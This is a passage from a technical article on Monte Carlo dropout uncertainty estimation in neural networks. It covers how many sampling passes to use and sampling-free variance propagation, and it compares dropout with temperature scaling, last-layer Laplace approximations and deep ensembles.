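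Scores improve faster than this at first. The expected Brier score on an input with T passes is its value with unlimited passes plus V/T, where V is the variance across passes, summed over the classes. Five passes therefore remove 80% of the excess from using a single pass, and 20 remove 95%. This fits what Ovadia and colleagues saw on blurred CIFAR-10 images, where the Brier score of all-layer dropout improved with diminishing returns beyond five passes. Extra passes had little effect for last-layer dropout, as expected when V is small.

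Other tests of predictive performance give similar numbers. *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, tests 1 to 100 passes on augmented CIFAR-10 with a deeply supervised network. Within 20 passes, the error fell more than one standard deviation below that of the deterministic pass, and it had levelled off by 100. In Bayesian SegNet, Kendall and colleagues found that averaging overtook the deterministic pass in global accuracy after about 6 passes and stopped improving after about 40. *On the Compactness, Efficiency, and Representation of 3D Convolutional Networks* (2017) found that 10 passes were enough for a network that labels brain scans. Higher dropout rates need more passes because they raise s. In the point-cloud experiment, extra passes helped most at the highest rates.

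Estimating the spread takes more passes than estimating the average. For roughly normal outputs, the relative error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(T − 1)), which is 24% with 10 passes, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100. A smaller s doesn't reduce this relative error, because the absolute error shrinks in proportion to s. *Active learning with MaskAL reduces annotation effort for training Mask R-CNN* (2021) compared certainty estimates with their values at 100 passes. The differences were largest below 10 passes, fell until about 40 and then stayed fairly level. In the sensor study, most of the improvement in the intervals came between 5 and 25 passes. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which used 200 passes, changing to 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

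A popular stopping rule can lead to too few passes. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) treats the number of passes as sufficient once more passes barely change the average uncertainty. Random errors in individual cases largely cancel in the average, so it can look stable while the ranking of patients by uncertainty is still changing. A stricter check is to run the whole test set twice with fresh masks and compare the two rankings.

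For all-layer dropout, 20 to 50 passes are a reasonable starting point. A last-layer mask allows many more. In the earlier network with 647,000 weights, 500 last-layer passes take about as much computation as five ordinary ones. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators that target the same averages and variances but need less computation for sampling.

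### Computing the variance without sampling

Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, replace the random passes with a calculation. It follows the noise from the first mask to the output:

1. At the first mask, each feature hⱼ gets the usual dropout variance, which is p(1 − p)hⱼ² in a network without rescaling. The masks are independent, so the covariance matrix Σ has only these variances, on its diagonal.
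2. A linear layer with weights W turns Σ into WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. A non-linear function turns Σ into approximately JΣJᵀ, where J holds the function's slopes at the current values.
4. Any later mask adds its own variance.

With last-layer dropout, only steps 1 and 2 come before the logits, so the logits' variance can be calculated exactly and only the softmax needs an approximation. Postels and colleagues tested the variance calculation in a regression network with a dropout mask at p = 0.1 before its last layer, and the sampled variance converged to the calculated value.

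Masks further back cause two kinds of error. The slopes in step 3 describe a function only near one point, and errors from successive layers accumulate. Storage is the other trouble. A layer with 100,000 features has a covariance matrix with 10 billion entries, so for images Postels and colleagues keep only the diagonal. Suppose one noisy feature with variance v feeds two units, each with weight 1, and the next layer adds them. Both units carry the same noise, so the true variance of the sum is 4v, but the diagonal version treats them as independent and gives 2v. (Weights of opposite sign would produce an error in the other direction.)

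In Bayesian SegNet with masks around the centre, the calculated variances were far too small. Their average absolute difference from the sampled variances was 93.7% of the average sampled variance. They were much better at ranking pixels by uncertainty, as pixels at the same quantile had similar error rates under both methods.

On nine small regression datasets, the calculation took 0.06 seconds and sampling took 3 to 5 seconds, but the sampling used 10,000 passes, far more than anyone needs in practice. The calculation also takes its prediction from a deterministic pass, so it can't recover the accuracy that averaging restored in LeNet. It is most reliable for last-layer dropout, where sampling already takes little compute.

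### How do the alternatives compare?

Temperature scaling takes less computation than the other alternatives and never changes the predicted class. But its constant is fitted to ordinary data, and Ovadia and colleagues found that ECE was low under mild shift but rose markedly under stronger shift. On their advertising data, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse median Brier score than no correction.

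The last-layer Laplace approximation is a closer rival to last-layer dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, put the two in the same category when a user samples from them, because both vary only the last layer on top of shared features. Laplace fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves. For features h, the variance of one logit is

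hᵀ Σ h, with Σ the inverse Hessian for that logit's weights

Unlike dropout, the Laplace approximation allows for correlated errors in the weights. Its covariance Σ also shrinks as examples accumulate, while the noise from dropout at a fixed rate does not. In a logistic regression with one weight, a feature of 1, a prior variance of 1 and predictions near 0.5, the Laplace variance after N examples is 1/(1 + N/4), which is 0.038 for 100 examples and 0.0004 for 10,000.

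A last layer with 500 features and 10 classes has 5,000 weights, so a full covariance matrix has 25 million entries. A common shortcut, the Kronecker factorisation, stores one 500 × 500 matrix and one 10 × 10 matrix instead. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses this factorisation with 20 samples as a baseline on CIFAR-10. The normal distribution is centred on the trained weights, so the average logits stay the same and accuracy should hardly change. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Bayesian last layers with correcting the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data.

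Deep ensembles also vary the features, because each network learns its own. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares a deep ensemble with MC dropout and a single network, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and five seeds. The corrupted images are at the highest of five severities. The last column gives the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

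| Method | Ordinary images: accuracy / NLL / ECE | Corrupted images: accuracy / NLL / ECE | AUROC for SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% / 0.237 / 0.034 | 55.8% / 2.545 / 0.323 | 0.893 |
| MC dropout | 93.6% / 0.210 / 0.021 | 57.8% / 2.054 / 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% / 0.152 / 0.007 | 57.5% / 1.682 / 0.206 | 0.924 |

MC dropout lowered accuracy by half a point on ordinary images and raised it by two points on corrupted ones. It improved NLL and ECE on both, but did not help with unfamiliar images. The ensemble was best on nearly everything. Zamyatin and colleagues write that it had the highest accuracy on every benchmark, although MC dropout was 0.3 points ahead on corrupted images, a gap within the error bars.

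Ensembles can be poorly calibrated under some shifts, as their ECE of 0.206 here shows. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports an ECE above 16% for ensembles of convolutional networks trained from scratch, on corrupted CIFAR-100. With a pretrained vision transformer on corrupted ImageNet, the ensemble's ECE was about 1–2%, while a single model's rose from 4% to 10%. These results suggest that the starting network can matter as much as the uncertainty method.

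The deep ensemble's advantage over MC dropout also shrinks on small tabular problems. On a breast cancer dataset in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), MC dropout tied with the deep ensemble on NLL and was slightly more accurate. Under shift on a speech-sound dataset, the ensemble had the better ECE and Brier score. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes MC dropout's poorer calibration relative to ensembles largely to its dependence on the dropout rate, which is another reason to tune the rate before drawing conclusions.

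The next table lists the trade-offs. In it, m is the number of operations or the storage needed for the whole network, d is the same for the last layer, and T is the number of passes or ensemble members.

| Method | Training | Cost of a prediction | Storage | Accuracy on ordinary data | Behaviour under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One network and one constant | m | m | Unchanged | Calibration fades as the shift grows |
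| Last-layer dropout | One network per rate tried | m + d(T − 1) | m | Almost unchanged | Often close to the plain network |
| Last-layer Laplace | One network and a fit of the last layer | m + d(T − 1) if sampled | m plus the covariance | Almost unchanged | Can widen far from the data, but depends on fixed features |
| All-layer dropout | One network per rate tried | mT | m | Slightly up or down | Often better calibrated; Brier score and accuracy vary |
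| Deep ensemble | T networks | mT | mT | Usually higher | Usually the best scores |

An ensemble doesn't need to be large. Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit with five networks, although going up to 50 still helped. Predicting with T passes of all-layer dropout takes as much compute as predicting with an ensemble of T networks, so dropout saves only on training and storage.

### Where each variant remains a reasonable choice

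All-layer dropout is most attractive when the network was already trained with dropout throughout, as many fine-tuned text transformers are. The user can then try it without retraining, and on those transformers it has ranked errors better than a single pass. It also suits small datasets on which the plain network overfits, provided there is time for 20 or more passes but no room to store several networks. It is a poor choice for a network already trained without dropout, unless validation shows that the network stays accurate.

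In deep convolutional networks with batch normalisation, dropout in only some layers is worth trying before dropout in every layer. Good places for it are the central units of an encoder–decoder, the head of a detector, or the positions after the last normalisation in each residual block.

Last-layer dropout suits a tight time budget and a network whose accuracy must not change. Its spread can still be informative. When Postels and colleagues trained Bayesian SegNet with a mask before the classifier and left pedestrians and cyclists out of training, their calculated uncertainty rose most, in relative terms, for those two classes. A user who only wants softer probabilities can get them from temperature scaling. One who wants a Bayesian last layer should also test a Laplace approximation, which needs no dropout rate and whose uncertainty shrinks with more data.
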